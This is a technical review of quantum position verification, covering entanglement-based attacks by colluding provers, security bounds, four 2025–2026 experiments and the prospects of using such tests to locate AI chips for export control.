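Suppose A sent a 1 in the diagonal basis and C got result 3. D then measures a 0, and both colluders flip it and answer 1. Their chance of passing a round rises from at most 0.854 to 1, and each round uses one entangled pair. They therefore need 281 pairs to pass the 281-photon test that had a soundness error of 2⁻⁶⁴ against colluders without entanglement.

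Adding more bases does not necessarily help the verifiers. In *Simplified instantaneous non-local quantum computation with applications to position-based cryptography* (2011), Beigi and König proposed a protocol that sends n qubits together in one of 2ⁿ bases. They proved it secure against colluders who share fewer than n/2 entangled pairs and exchange only classical messages. *The Garden-Hose Game* (Buhrman, Fehr and colleagues, 2011) showed that colluders with n pairs can break it. Teleportation again only rearranges the possible states within each basis, so the colluders can correct the answer afterwards.

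Other bases resist better, but the colluders can exploit photon loss. Whatever the basis, one of the four results leaves the photon unchanged. If B names the basis directly, colluders with one pair per photon can answer correctly in at least a quarter of the rounds and report the other photons as lost. However many bases the verifiers use, the colluders can perfectly imitate an honest prover at the end of 30 km of fibre, where only a quarter of the photons arrive. *Breaking simple quantum position verification protocols with little entanglement* (2020) focuses on attacks that use little entanglement against simple protocols of this kind.

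### Enough entanglement breaks every standard protocol

Buhrman and colleagues proved that the weakness is general. In the protocols they consider, the verifiers send classical or quantum challenges, the prover, who has no secret key, applies a publicly known operation to them, and the verifiers judge the replies and their timing. Colluders with enough pre-shared entanglement can pass any such protocol, with a chance of failure as small as they like. The theorem also covers protocols with many rounds, even overlapping ones.

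The simple attack doesn't work in general because the prover's operation may turn a flip into a more complicated error, which the colluders cannot correct afterwards. Buhrman and colleagues solve this with an idea of Lev Vaidman's. Suppose C holds n qubits, and only D knows which operation the prover should apply. (If B has sent D any qubits, D first teleports them to C.)

1. C teleports the qubits to D but does not wait to tell D the results.
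2. D applies the operation and teleports the qubits back, also without waiting.
3. With probability 1/4ⁿ, C's measurements caused no change. C then has the right state apart from simple flips, which it can undo once D's results arrive.
4. Otherwise the operation acted on the wrong state. C knows what went wrong but D does not. They prepared a separate group of entangled pairs for each possible error, and C teleports the qubits through the group that matches the actual one.
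5. D applies the appropriate repair to every group and teleports everything back. If C's new measurements caused another change, they repeat the last two steps with more groups.

D cannot tell when an attempt has succeeded, so it continues for an agreed number of attempts. The colluders exchange their results only after the last attempt, in a single crossing of the distance between them. The other steps are local and, in the model, take no time.

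The number of entangled pairs needed is an exponential of an exponential of n, because each attempt multiplies the number of groups by about 4ⁿ and the number of attempts also grows in proportion to 4ⁿ. Even for two qubits, a 99% chance of success takes 72 attempts, and the last one alone would use more than 10⁸⁰ pairs, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Beigi and König reduced this to a single exponential by replacing ordinary teleportation with port-based teleportation. As *Advances in Quantum Teleportation* (2015) explains, the two sides share many entangled pairs, called ports. The sender measures its qubit jointly with its halves of all the pairs, which gives a port number. The qubit's state appears at that port on the receiver's side and needs no correction. D can therefore apply the prover's operation to every port before learning which one holds the state. If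 the operation is a measurement, D sends C all the outcomes, C sends D the port number, and both use the outcome for that port. With any finite number of ports the state arrives slightly distorted, but the distortion approaches zero as the number of ports grows.

### A protocol that costs the colluders more than the prover

An attack that needs an exponential amount of entanglement may never be feasible. A protocol could therefore still be secure in practice if the honest prover needed little equipment and every attack needed an unrealistic number of entangled pairs. Judging this requires comparing the least entanglement that any known attack needs with the largest number of qubits the attackers can hold while the protocol is still provably secure.

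For n photons sent at once in two bases, the amount of entanglement the attack needs is fairly close to the amount that security proofs can rule out. The attack needs n entangled pairs, or 2n qubits. According to *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026), Tomamichel and colleagues' proof still holds if the colluders' shared state contains fewer than about 0.228n qubits. For 1,000 photons, the protocol is secure against colluders with fewer than about 228 qubits, and colluders with 2,000 can break it. If the colluders can exchange only classical messages, a later proof raises the limit to almost n qubits each. Either way, the honest prover has to measure about as many photons as the colluders need entangled pairs, so the verifiers gain no advantage by sending more photons.

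The f(x, y) protocols, including qubit routing, might give the verifiers an advantage over the colluders. The honest prover handles a single photon however long the strings x and y are, and *The Garden-Hose Game* expresses the hope that increasing their length n forces the colluders to use more entanglement.

### Attacks as plumbing

*The Garden-Hose Game* studies attacks on qubit routing by comparing them with a puzzle about water. Pipes run between C and D. C knows only x, D knows only y, and they may not talk. C connects a tap to one pipe, and either player may use hoses to join pairs of pipe ends on its own side. They win if the water comes out on C's side when f(x, y) is 0 and on D's side when it is 1.

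Each pipe stands for an entangled pair, and the water stands for the photon. Joining two pipe ends means jointly measuring one half of each pair, which teleports the photon onwards through the second pair. The colluders make their measurements as soon as they receive their strings, then exchange x, y and the results. Whichever colluder ends up with the photon undoes the changes that teleportation made to its state and sends it to the verifier on that side.

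For example, let x and y be single bits and let f be 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Three pipes, labelled 0, 1 and "return", are enough. C connects the tap to the pipe labelled x, and D joins the pipe labelled y to the return pipe. If the bits are equal, the water flows back to C. If they differ, it comes out at D's end.

A similar scheme works for any f. The colluders prepare one pipe for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings x, plus one spare. C connects the tap to the pipe for its own string. D finds the strings that would make f equal to 0 and joins their pipes two at a time, using the spare if the number of pipes is odd. The water returns to C if it enters one of the joined pipes, and otherwise stays with D. The attack needs 2ⁿ + 1 entangled pairs, one per pipe, which is 1,025 for strings of 10 bits and about 10³⁰ for strings of 100 bits.

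The same arrangement of pipes breaks the version in which f chooses the basis. C measures every open end on its side in the basis for f = 0, and D measures those on its side in the basis for f = 1. The photon always comes out on the side that used the right basis, and after the colluders exchange results, both can work out the bit.

Many functions need far fewer pipes. *The Garden-Hose Game* reports methods that use a number of pipes proportional to n for testing whether two strings are equal and for the inner product (whether the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd). More generally, the number of pipes is polynomial in n for any function that a computer can evaluate with working memory proportional to log n. Long strings alone don't make a scheme secure. If D needs only k bits about x to work out f, 2ᵏ + 1 pipes suffice. For example, if the function uses only a 10-bit checksum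 of x, the colluders can break the scheme with 1,025 entangled pairs, even if the strings are a million bits long.

Designers want a function that the honest prover can compute easily but that requires a huge number of pipes. Some functions do require exponentially many, but the proof is a counting argument that does not identify one. For specific functions such as the inner product, the paper proves only that the number of pipes is at least about n/log n. Proving that some efficiently computable function needs more than polynomially many pipes would also settle a famous open problem, by showing that some problems solvable in polynomial time cannot be solved with logarithmic memory.

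Even such a proof would apply only to colluders who use this kind of teleportation. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) concludes only that an efficient general attack, if one exists, must use other ingredients as well. Behera and Goyal note that later work improved several of the attacks, so 2ⁿ + 1 is an upper limit on what the colluders need, not an estimate of it.

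### Bounds that hold for any strategy

Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman, in *A single-qubit position verification protocol that is secure against multi-qubit attacks* (2021), did not restrict the colluders to teleportation. According to Behera and Goyal's summary, if f is chosen at random, colluders with fewer than about n/2 qubits each have at least a fixed chance of failing in every round. Repeating the round then makes the soundness error as small as the verifiers like. Escolà-Farràs and Speelman proved a similar bound of n/2 − 5 qubits for lossy channels. For strings of 100 bits, the protocol is therefore secure against colluders with 45 qubits each, while the general plumbing attack needs 10³⁰ pairs. Nobody knows where between these figures the attack that needs the least entanglement lies.

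A linear bound would be useful in practice because ordinary bits are much easier to handle than qubits. With strings of a million bits, which fit in 125 kilobytes each, the colluders would each need about half a million qubits. But a random function has no short description, so the honest prover would need a table with an entry for every pair of strings. For strings of 20 bits, that table fills 137 gigabytes, and the proof then covers colluders with only five qubits each. A real protocol has to use a function with a short program, and the proof does not show which of these functions are safe.

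Behera and Goyal cite a 2025 result that partly fills this gap. It shows that the number of entangled pairs colluders need grows at least in proportion to n for several specific functions. The bound applies only to attacks that never fail or, for qubit routing, never fail for one of the two values of f. Real verifiers tolerate some errors, so colluders do not need a perfect attack.

The time it takes to send the strings also limits their effective length. Two colluders 1 km on either side of the claimed position can share everything except what arrives in the last 6.7 microseconds. At 10 gigabits per second, that is about 67,000 bits of each string, which gives a bound of about 33,000 qubits per colluder, however much the verifiers sent earlier.

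In 2014, Dominique Unruh worked instead in the random oracle model, where parties can only query the hash function. His proof limits the number of queries the colluders make, not the number of qubits they hold, and allows any number of queries that is polynomial in the security parameter. This limit helps against the plumbing attack, in which D has to evaluate f for every string that C might have received, or about 10³⁰ evaluations for 100-bit strings. However, a real hash function is a public program that colluders can study, and the proof does not cover attacks that exploit its structure.

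Liu, Liu and Qian (2022) designed protocols in which the verifiers send and receive only classical messages, although the prover still needs a quantum computer. In the random oracle model, these protocols are secure however much entanglement the colluders share in advance. This assumes that the colluders are limited to polynomial time and that the Learning with Errors problem is hard even for quantum computers.

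| Protocol | Proved secure against | Known attack | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| n photons at once, two bases | About 0.228n qubits in total | n pairs | None |
| The same, with only classical messages between colluders | Almost n qubits each | n pairs | No quantum link between colluders |
| One photon, f(x, y) | About n/2 qubits each | At most 2ⁿ + 1 pairs | f is a random function |
| Unruh's protocol | Any polynomial number of queries | Exponentially many pairs | The hash function behaves randomly |

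### Asking for the photon at a random moment

Behera and Goyal published their preprint in September 2026. Goyal also co-wrote both impossibility proofs, the classical one in 2009 and the quantum one in 2011. The new protocol makes colluders use up entanglement even while the verifiers are silent.

1. A sends the prover a photon with a random bit in one of the two usual bases, and the prover stores it.
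2. The verifiers secretly choose one of themselves and a random moment.
3. The chosen verifier sends a request that reaches the claimed position at that moment. The other verifier stays silent.
4. The prover immediately returns the photon to the verifier that asked for it, which checks its arrival time and its bit.

If the request could come at only one moment, the colluders would need only one entangled pair. Suppose the request is due at the claimed position at time T, and C holds the photon. If the request comes from A, it reaches C 0.167 ms before T, and C can return the photon in time. If no request has arrived by then, C teleports the photon to D. C's measurement result reaches D 0.167 ms after T, just soon enough for D to answer B.

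Now suppose there are 1,000 possible moments. At the first, C hears nothing and teleports the photon to D. At the second, D hears nothing and has to teleport it back, since A might ask next. The colluders may use up 1,000 pairs in a round in which the honest prover only keeps one photon and returns it. Behera and Goyal call this "I sleep, you work".

The colluders cannot prepare with less entanglement. In the proof, as in Tomamichel and colleagues', A makes an entangled pair and keeps one photon. Whichever colluder can return the prover's photon holds something fully entangled with A's photon, so the other colluder holds nothing entangled with it. If the ability to answer passes from one colluder to the other using only classical messages, the entanglement they share must fall by at least one pair's worth. Much of the preprint extends this argument to colluders who sometimes fail.

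The prover can also store a list of R photons. Each request then specifies one of them, which A replaces after the round. The colluders have to move the whole list at every possible moment. Over m rounds with s possible moments each, the honest parties exchange only R + 2m photons. In the discrete-time theorem, colluders with more than a negligible chance of passing need room for a number of qubits that is at least about sRm divided by the square of the logarithm of the security parameter. By choosing s, R and m, a designer can make this number any desired power of the number of photons the honest parties exchange.

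Behera and Goyal believe that, without a random oracle, every earlier protocol required at least as many resources from the honest parties as the proven minimum for colluders. But their comparison gives a classical bit the same weight as a qubit, which hides the practical appeal of the f(x, y) protocols.

For actual numbers of rounds, the guarantee is weak. Colluders whose chance of passing is at least (1 − 10⁻⁷)ᵏ, where k is less than m, must have room for more than

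⌊m/k⌋ × R × (0.18(s − 2.5) − 1)

qubits, where ⌊m/k⌋ is m/k rounded down. With one stored photon and 1,000 possible moments, this proves that colluders with 178 qubits pass less than 1% of the time, but only after about 46 million rounds. If the verifiers are 300 km apart, each round takes at least 2 ms, so the test would last more than a day. A soundness error of 2⁻⁶⁴ would take more than ten days. The protocol is probably much stronger than this, since colluders who simply bet on one verifier lose half the rounds. But the verifiers also reject the prover after a single failed round, so one lost photon among the 46 million is enough to fail an honest prover.

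### The premise that continuous time removes

Under the continuous-time theorem, the protocol is secure against colluders with any finite amount of entanglement if the request can come at any real-valued moment within a fixed interval. Their chance of passing becomes negligible as the security parameter grows, without any limit on their qubits set in advance.

To prove this, Behera and Goyal turn an attack on the continuous protocol into an attack on the discrete one. Choosing a random moment in one second is equivalent to choosing a random starting point in the first 1/s of a second, then randomly choosing one of s moments spaced 1/s of a second apart, beginning at that point. For at least one starting point, the attack must work at least as well as it does on average. The colluders could therefore use the same qubits to beat a discrete protocol with s moments. But the number of qubits needed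 to beat the discrete protocol grows without limit as s increases, so for large enough s the colluders cannot have enough.

The 2011 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that all classical inputs, including the time of the challenge, come from fixed finite sets. Its attack uses some entanglement at every moment when a challenge might arrive, and a finite supply cannot cover infinitely many moments. If time is discrete, the 2011 theorem applies, and the new protocol can only increase the entanglement the attack needs.

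Behera and Goyal acknowledge that no real equipment can choose and use an exact real-valued time. They respond that the discrete protocol improves with better clocks, and they mention a 2025 optical clock that ticks about 10¹⁵ times a second. They also note that the number of usable moments depends on the rest of the equipment and on processing time. For example, if the verifiers tolerate a delay of 1 nanosecond, colluders need to act only about once per nanosecond, so a one-second interval contains about a billion useful moments.

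The security proofs also assume that the colluders can send each other only classical messages during the protocol. This covers the standard teleportation attacks, but physics also allows colluders to send each other photons through a fibre. If the possible moments were at least 0.333 ms apart, C and D could pass the stored photon back and forth without any entanglement. With closer moments, they could send each other new entangled pairs to replace those they use up. Their registers would then not need to hold the pairs for every round at once, and the main constraint would be how many pairs per second their link can deliver.

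The honest prover needs a quantum memory that keeps photons intact until the request comes and then releases the right one immediately. The verifiers time the photon's return, so slow fibre makes the position less precise, as in qubit routing.

On a line, fixed verifiers can test any position between them. In two or three dimensions, two verifiers are still enough, but the proof requires them to move for each claimed position so that they are on opposite sides of it and equally far away. If they stayed fixed, they could test only the midpoint between them.

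## What the quantum experiments have demonstrated

Since 2025, four research groups have reported experiments on quantum position verification. Three located a prover in a region that contains neither verifier, which no classical protocol can do against colluding provers. However, their security proofs cover only colluders with few resources, and each proof assumes a limit on a different resource.

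### Comparing two photons

*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (Kanneworff, Poortvliet and colleagues, 2025) reports the earliest experiment, which used a protocol that tolerates any amount of photon loss if the colluders have no entanglement. Each verifier sends the prover a photon. The verifiers secretly give the two photons either the same polarisation or perpendicular ones, and the prover has to say which.

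The two photons meet at a beam splitter, which sends a single photon to either of two exits at random. Two identical photons always leave through the same exit, an effect called Hong-Ou-Mandel interference, while photons with perpendicular polarizations choose their exits independently. Behind each exit, a second beam splitter leads to two detectors. The prover answers "same" if both detectors on one side fire and "different" if one fires on each side. If a photon is lost, fewer than two detectors fire and the prover reports no result.

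With perfect equipment, an honest prover correctly identifies all identical pairs of photons and two thirds of perpendicular pairs, an average of 5/6 (83%). Colluders without entanglement can be right at most 2/3 (67%) of the time. In the experiment, the honest prover correctly identified 66% of the perpendicular pairs but only 48% of the identical ones, an average of 57%. Colluders would have done better than that, and Kanneworff and colleagues state that they cannot claim fully secure verification.

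They blame the photon source, which sometimes emitted more than one photon at a time and whose successive photons were not similar enough. According to their model, one of the best existing sources would raise the score for identical photons from 48% to 87%. The experiment also left out parts of the protocol: a 200 m fibre replaced the distance, no channel carried the answers back, and all the photons used one basis. Colluders who know the basis can measure both photons, exchange the results and always answer correctly, so the experiment tested the prover's measurement but did not exclude any attackers.

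### The Bell test

A quantum protocol can also fail because its equipment doesn't work as described. For example, a faulty source might send several photons with the same polarisation, which would give colluders copies they could not make themselves. The second experiment uses a Bell test to remove the need to trust the quantum equipment.

One version of the test is a game for two separated stations. The first receives a random bit a and must immediately return a bit x, while the second receives a random bit b and must immediately return a bit y. They win if x and y are equal, except when a and b are both 1, in which case x and y must differ. The stations can agree on a strategy beforehand, but even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not carry either station's input bit to the other before the other answers.

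Without entanglement, the stations win at most 75% of the time. Write x₀ and x₁ for the first station's planned answers to 0 and 1, and y₀ and y₁ for the second station's. To win every time, they need

x₀ = y₀, x₀ = y₁, x₁ = y₀ and x₁ ≠ y₁.

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. Any plan therefore fails for at least one of the four pairs of questions, and choosing between plans at random doesn't help. If the stations share an entangled pair and each uses the question it receives to set its measurement angle, they can win 85.4% of the time.

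A success rate reliably above 75% is therefore evidence of entanglement, regardless of who built the devices or how they work. Physicists call a protocol with this property device-independent. The reasoning has two well-known loopholes. A hidden signal might pass between the stations, or a device might answer only favorable questions and make the other rounds look like photon losses. In a loophole-free test, experimenters choose the questions too late for a signal between the stations to affect the answers, and they count every round, including those in which a photon is lost.

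### Locating a prover with untrusted devices

Kavuri and colleagues used such a test to verify position in a building of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Verifiers A and B were 195.1 m apart, and the prover was 92.8 m from B.

1. A source at A tries to make an entangled pair. One photon waits in a loop of fibre at A and the other goes to the prover.
2. A and B each send the prover a random bit. The exclusive-or of the two bits selects one of two measurement angles.
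3. The prover measures its photon and sends the result to both verifiers. "No photon" also counts as a result.
4. At nearly the same time, A measures its own photon at a randomly chosen angle.

Two colluders can both learn the angle in time, but each must answer its own verifier before it can learn what the other measured. Both answers would have to be correlated with A's result strongly enough to pass the Bell test. Colluders who share no entanglement cannot achieve this, for the same reason that entanglement is monogamous.

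The verifiers score the rounds like a series of bets. They start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each round by a number that depends on the results. The rules ensure that colluders can never expect the stake to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 2⁶⁴ is at most 2⁻⁶⁴. An honest prover's stake grows slowly. Only about one round in 350 produced a photon pair, so a test needed 30 million rounds, or two minutes, to exclude colluders without entanglement. A version that allows colluders a little entanglement needed four minutes. The honest prover passed 224 of 232 tests of the first kind and 102 of 103 of the second.

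The prover's region was about 79 m long, while even an ideal classical protocol cannot narrow the region to less than the 195.1 m between the verifiers. Kavuri and colleagues report that their region is 4.48 times shorter, and 4.53 times smaller in volume, than a classical protocol with the same delays would give. Both ratios seem too high by one. The same timings give a classical region about 274 m long, or 3.5 times 79 m. The ratio comes to 4.48 only if the overlap between the two colluders' regions is counted twice. Counting it once would also reduce the advantage in volume to about 3.5.

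The main weakness is how little prior entanglement the proof allows the colluders. On a scale where one fully entangled pair of qubits scores 1, the limit is an average of 0.000008 per round. The experiment's own source produces 0.002 per round, or 250 times as much. Kavuri and colleagues show that the protocol they ran can be broken by colluders who share two such weakly entangled pairs per round. This is partly because the protocol uses the exclusive-or of two bits, which is also the function in the three-pipe example of the garden-hose attack.

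Longer challenges would increase the proven protection, but only slowly. If each verifier sent 229 bits and the protocol ran for six times as many rounds, colluders would need at least one entangled three-state system per round. The proof covers an explicit, quickly computable function and assumes no limit on the colluders' classical memory or communication.

Even with device independence, the verifiers must trust their clocks, random number generators and ordinary computers, and must shield the measuring station. If the colluders have no prior entanglement, the proof also requires that the photon meant for the prover doesn't leak to the far side before the round begins.

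### Weak laser pulses and a very large table

The third experiment used the f(x, y) protocol with two bases, in which the photon may travel slowly as long as the strings x and y travel fast. Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, replaced the single photon with a weak laser pulse, which is much easier to produce. The number of photons per pulse is random, and at the experiment's average of 0.52, about 59% of pulses are empty, 31% contain one photon and 10% contain more.

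Pulses with several photons are a security risk because all the photons in a pulse have the same polarisation. One colluder can keep a photon and send another to its partner without copying anything. The security analysis therefore assumes that the colluders answer perfectly in every round with such a pulse.

A correct answer earns about 0.043 points, a missing answer loses 0.050 and a wrong answer loses 1, so one error cancels 23 correct answers. In rounds with exactly one photon, colluders within the proof's limits cannot expect a positive score. Fan-Yuan and colleagues added the most that colluders could gain from the other pulses and from luck, and set the pass mark at −242,972 for 10 million rounds. The pass mark is negative because most rounds produce no answer. In five tests of about five seconds each, the honest prover averaged −232,824 and passed every time. The soundness error is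 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Each verifier sent a string of 20 bits, and the prover used the strings to look up the basis in a 137-gigabyte table of random entries. One lookup took 117 nanoseconds, nearly half of the prover's total delay. The verifiers sent all the bits at once on laser beams of different colours, so that the prover did not have to wait for them to arrive one by one.

The strings travelled through hollow-core fibre, about 980 m from each verifier to the prover. This added only 22 ns to the time light would need in a vacuum. Ordinary fibre would have added about 1.5 microseconds in each direction and made the prover's region almost a kilometre long.

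With a total delay of 247.8 ns, the region was 74.3 m long. Fan-Yuan and colleagues call this building-scale precision, but the figure applies only along the line between the verifiers. If the verifiers are 1.96 km apart in a straight line, the same delay allows a region that extends about 540 m across that line. Kavuri and colleagues say the experiment simulated the distance with spools of fibre, so the 2 km in the headline is the length of the fibre, not the distance between stations in the field.

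With 20-bit strings, Escolà-Farràs and Speelman's bound applies only to colluders who each hold at most five qubits per round. Raising the limit to six qubits would require two more bits in each string and 16 times as much memory, and raising it to ten would require about 144 petabytes of memory.

Fan-Yuan and colleagues express the same limit as a rate. At two million rounds per second, colluders would have to distribute at least 10 million entangled pairs per second, more than 100 times what current technology can do. This is a serious obstacle if they must create the pairs as they use them. With good quantum memories, they could instead store pairs beforehand, and a whole test would use 50 million at that rate. However, the proof stops at five qubits, so an attack may need more. The general garden-hose attack would need about a million pairs per round, and nobody knows how far that number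 could be reduced.

The experiment also relies on the implicit assumptions about shared random bits and reported losses that *Efficient Multi-basis Quantum Position Verification Secure against Generalized Adversaries* identified in the earlier proof. The prover detected about 70% of photons, above the roughly 50% that the original proof requires, but it is unclear how much of that margin would remain against fully general colluders.

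### A prover that makes its own photon pairs

The fourth experiment reverses the direction of the quantum signal. In *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026) put the source of entangled pairs at the prover, and only one verifier needs quantum equipment.

1. The prover makes an entangled pair, sends one photon to the quantum verifier and keeps the other in a 42 m loop of fibre.
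2. Each verifier sends a random four-bit string. A table of 256 random entries turns the two strings into one of 16 bases.
3. The prover measures its photon in that basis and sends the result to both verifiers.
4. The verifiers keep only the rounds in which the quantum verifier detected its photon and had measured in the same basis.

Photons lost on the way to the quantum verifier slow the test down but do not weaken its security. The quantum verifier receives its photon 137 ns after the other verifier sends its string, but light needs 222 ns to cover the 66.5 m between the two verifiers. Nobody near the quantum verifier can know the basis yet, so colluders cannot make the photon disappear only when the basis is unfavorable to them. Losses at the prover still affect security because the prover reports them after learning the basis.

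The prover in the experiment measured only 20% of its photons successfully. That would be far too few if the protocol used two bases, but it used 16, and colluders who guess the basis are right only 6.25% of the time. The prover answered 19.96% of the 260,000 valid rounds, narrowly above the required 19.86%, and 1.23% of its answers were wrong, narrowly below the limit of 1.31%. The two verifiers received different results only once.

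Kon and colleagues collected the data in 22 minutes, not counting pauses. In their calibration run, pauses made the total time about four times the net collection time. The soundness error was 10⁻², so colluders of the kind considered could pass one test in 100. Lowering it to 2⁻⁶⁴ would take 1.5 million valid rounds and 130 minutes of data.

The distance bounds were 58.1 m from the quantum verifier and 64.6 m from the other. Each bound is less than the distance between the verifiers, so the region excludes both verifiers, though it comes within 2 m of the quantum verifier. The region is 56 m long, compared with about 123 m for a classical protocol with the same delays.

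These results hold only for colluders who use the same strategy independently in every round and make very few queries to the function f. The first restriction is necessary partly because the verifier's liquid crystals change basis slowly, so many consecutive rounds share one basis, and colluders who guess it correctly once can use it again. Even with faster switching, the current proof would require about 500 million valid rounds to rule out general attacks, which would take 29 days at the experiment's rate.

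The second restriction is harder to accept, since each verifier's string has only 16 possible values and anyone can read the whole table. Colluders could pass with 16 shared entangled pairs per round, using a variant of the garden-hose attack. Colluder C, near the quantum verifier, makes an entangled pair and sends the verifier one photon, as the honest prover would. C teleports the other photon to colluder D through the shared pair whose number matches the string x. D knows only y, so it measures its half of each shared pair in the basis that would be right if x matched that pair's number. When they exchange messages, both learn which of D's 16 results counts. By claiming a loss whenever teleportation has changed the photon, they answer 25% of rounds without errors, more than the 19.86% required.

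The proof applies to colluders who share entanglement, but not to colluders who make this many lookups. Kon and colleagues acknowledge that four-bit strings protect only against colluders who make few lookups. They kept the strings short because a longer calculation would have added too much delay over such a small distance. They propose using strings of 128 or 256 bits with a standard hash function. With 128 bits, the same attack would need 2¹²⁸ pairs.

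Unlike the Bell-test protocol, this one also assumes that the verifier's measuring device works as specified. Researchers have blinded similar detectors with bright light in attacks on quantum key distribution, a related technology for sharing secret keys. Kon and colleagues left protection against such attacks for later work.

### The results side by side

The table gives the size of the prover's region along and across the line between the verifiers. The widths follow from the published distances and delays if the prover is on that line.

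| | Kanneworff and colleagues | Kavuri and colleagues | Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Kon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum signal | One photon from each verifier | Entangled pairs made at a verifier | Weak laser pulses from a verifier | Entangled pairs made by the prover |
| Distance between verifiers | Simulated with 200 m of fibre | 195.1 m | About 2 km of fibre | 66.5 m |
| Challenge bits from each verifier | None | 1 | 20 | 4 |
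| Rounds in one test | No complete test | 30 or 60 million | 10 million | 260,000 valid rounds |
| Duration | Five hours of measurements | 2 or 4 minutes | 5 seconds | 22 minutes of data |
| Region, along and across | None | 79 m by 190 m | 74 m by 540 m | 56 m by 100 m |
| Soundness error | None | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻² |
| Colluders excluded | None | Those with almost no prior entanglement | Those with up to five qubits each per round | Those who repeat one strategy and make few queries |

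The experiment with the smallest soundness error, 2⁻⁶⁴, also assumes the strictest limit on the colluders' entanglement. Running it for longer would not improve security against colluders who have two of the source's own entangled pairs per round.

### Short lines and fast electronics

The three regions have similar lengths because the delays were similar. In each experiment, the signals and equipment took roughly 190 to 260 ns longer than light would need for the journey, and each extra nanosecond adds 30 cm to the region's length. The prover had to receive the challenges, choose a basis, switch a high-voltage optical device and detect a photon within that time.

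All three teams used two verifiers roughly in line with the prover. In this arrangement, the region widens as the verifiers move apart, even if the delay stays the same. With verifiers 12 km apart, a delay of 250 ns would allow a region about 1.3 km across. More verifiers in other directions could narrow it. The proof by Kavuri and colleagues covers attackers anywhere in three-dimensional space, but Kon and colleagues have not yet extended theirs beyond a line.

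The teams disagree about how easily they could extend the classical links. Kavuri and colleagues say radio and laser links are mature technologies that should adapt readily to longer distances. Kon and colleagues, who also hope to use radio, report that the point-to-point links now on sale are too slow to be practical.

Photon loss sets another limit. Kon and colleagues calculate that the Bell-test experiment could reach at most 6.0 km and the laser experiment 11.3 km, while their own protocol could exceed 100 km with better fibre. These distances are projections, and several of the researchers are inventors on a patent for the protocol. At 100 km, the prover would also have to store its photon for at least 156 microseconds if the other photon travelled through ordinary fibre, which would cause further losses.

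Two of the four papers have passed peer review. Kanneworff and colleagues published theirs in *Quantum Science and Technology* in 2025, and Fan-Yuan and colleagues published theirs in *Nature Physics* in 2026. The other two seem to be available only as preprints. Kavuri and colleagues took their data in autumn 2024, posted their paper in January 2026 and revised it in August. They call their experiment the first complete demonstration of a quantum position verification protocol. Fan-Yuan and colleagues, whose preprint followed in February, wrote that nobody had yet reported one.

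There appears to have been no fifth experiment of this kind as of November 2026, and the newest papers are theoretical. *Authenticating quantum key distribution through random position checks* (2026) combines position checks with secret key generation. *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* proposes running the Bell test between two or more devices on the prover's side, so the verifiers need no quantum equipment and send no photons. The hardware for such a test already exists, but the timing works only if the verifiers and devices are suitably placed.

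## What quantum methods would change for locating a chip

A device that passes a quantum test doesn't have to be an AI chip, or even be connected to one. According to Kavuri and colleagues, a pass shows that somebody inside the target region carried out a quantum operation that depended on the verifiers' challenges. An owner could keep a rack of optical equipment in Singapore, ship the 1,000 GPUs that should be next to it to Shenzhen, and still pass every test. The security proofs don't rule this out, because they cover only cheats who have no device at the claimed position.

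*Private proofs of when and where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to the formal definition of position verification that the field has used since 2009. The definition guarantees that at least one of the colluding provers was at the position, but not that it was the prover whose location matters.

### Linking the chip to the quantum device

A GPU cannot measure photons, so an ordinary cable would have to connect it to the quantum device, and the owner can lengthen that cable. Locating the chip requires a link between the GPU and the device that nobody can relay. No published protocol appears to provide one, so any estimate of how well a possible link would work is an inference.

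The obvious way to link the chip to the quantum device is to have the chip sign the device's answer with its attestation key. Suppose it must sign before the deadline. If nobody has copied the key, ordinary timing already locates the chip. If the owner has copied it, another processor beside the quantum device can sign instead. The quantum test adds little in either case, and it loses its precision because a signature that takes 1 ms stretches a region about 75 m long to 300 km. If the chip signs after the deadline, the signature can come from anywhere.

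A key inside the quantum device has the same weakness. *Quantum Tagging* (Kent, Munro and Spiller, 2010) set out to locate a device, called a tag. *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data* (Kent, 2010) added a secret string that the tag shares with distant stations. If an adversary cannot look inside the tag, the stations can authenticate its location indefinitely, however much entanglement the adversary has. The protocol relies on quantum key distribution between the tag and at least one station. In export control, however, the adversary is the owner, who has physical access to the tag and might extract and copy the string.

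Girish and colleagues suggest that the verifiers could give the prover a quantum signing token, a quantum state that can sign messages but that nobody, not even its owner, can copy. If the prover had to sign its answers with the token, passing the test should show where the token was. The researchers acknowledge that even the token's location is hard to define, because the state might be spread over several places in an error-correcting code. For chips, a further problem is that the owner could move the token to another device. The token would also have to survive for years.

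That leaves physically sealing the chip and the quantum device together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The enclosure would need its own key or token. Otherwise, the owner could move the enclosure and leave another quantum device in its place. Inspectors could instead seal the whole room, but then they could put a classical verifier beside the racks, and ordinary ranging would be enough. Quantum position verification therefore still seems to need either the copy-resistant key or the sealed room.

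One could also try to locate computing power instead of a particular chip. Suppose choosing the measurement required a calculation that takes 1,000 GPUs a millisecond. Those GPUs would have to be within a few hundred kilometres of the quantum device to deliver the result in time. However, the test would interrupt customers' work, and any equally fast hardware would pass. Such a protocol also has no security proof.

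### What each site would need

Kon and colleagues sketch a city network based on their protocol, in which the prover makes the photon pairs. The network would need the following equipment.

- Each site needs a source of entangled photons, a fibre loop or quantum memory to store one photon of each pair, fast polarisation switches and single-photon detectors.
- At least one verifier needs a fibre link to the site and equipment to measure single photons. It can serve many sites.
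- The other verifiers need only precisely surveyed positions, synchronised clocks, and radio or laser links.

The verifiers also have to surround the site, and their layout affects how long one photon must be stored while its partner travels slowly through fibre. If the site is 12 km from the quantum verifier, on the straight line between it and a classical verifier, the storage time is at least 19 microseconds. If the classical verifier is 60 degrees away from the site, as seen from the quantum verifier, the storage time rises to 39 microseconds, and storing the photon that long takes about 8 km of fibre.

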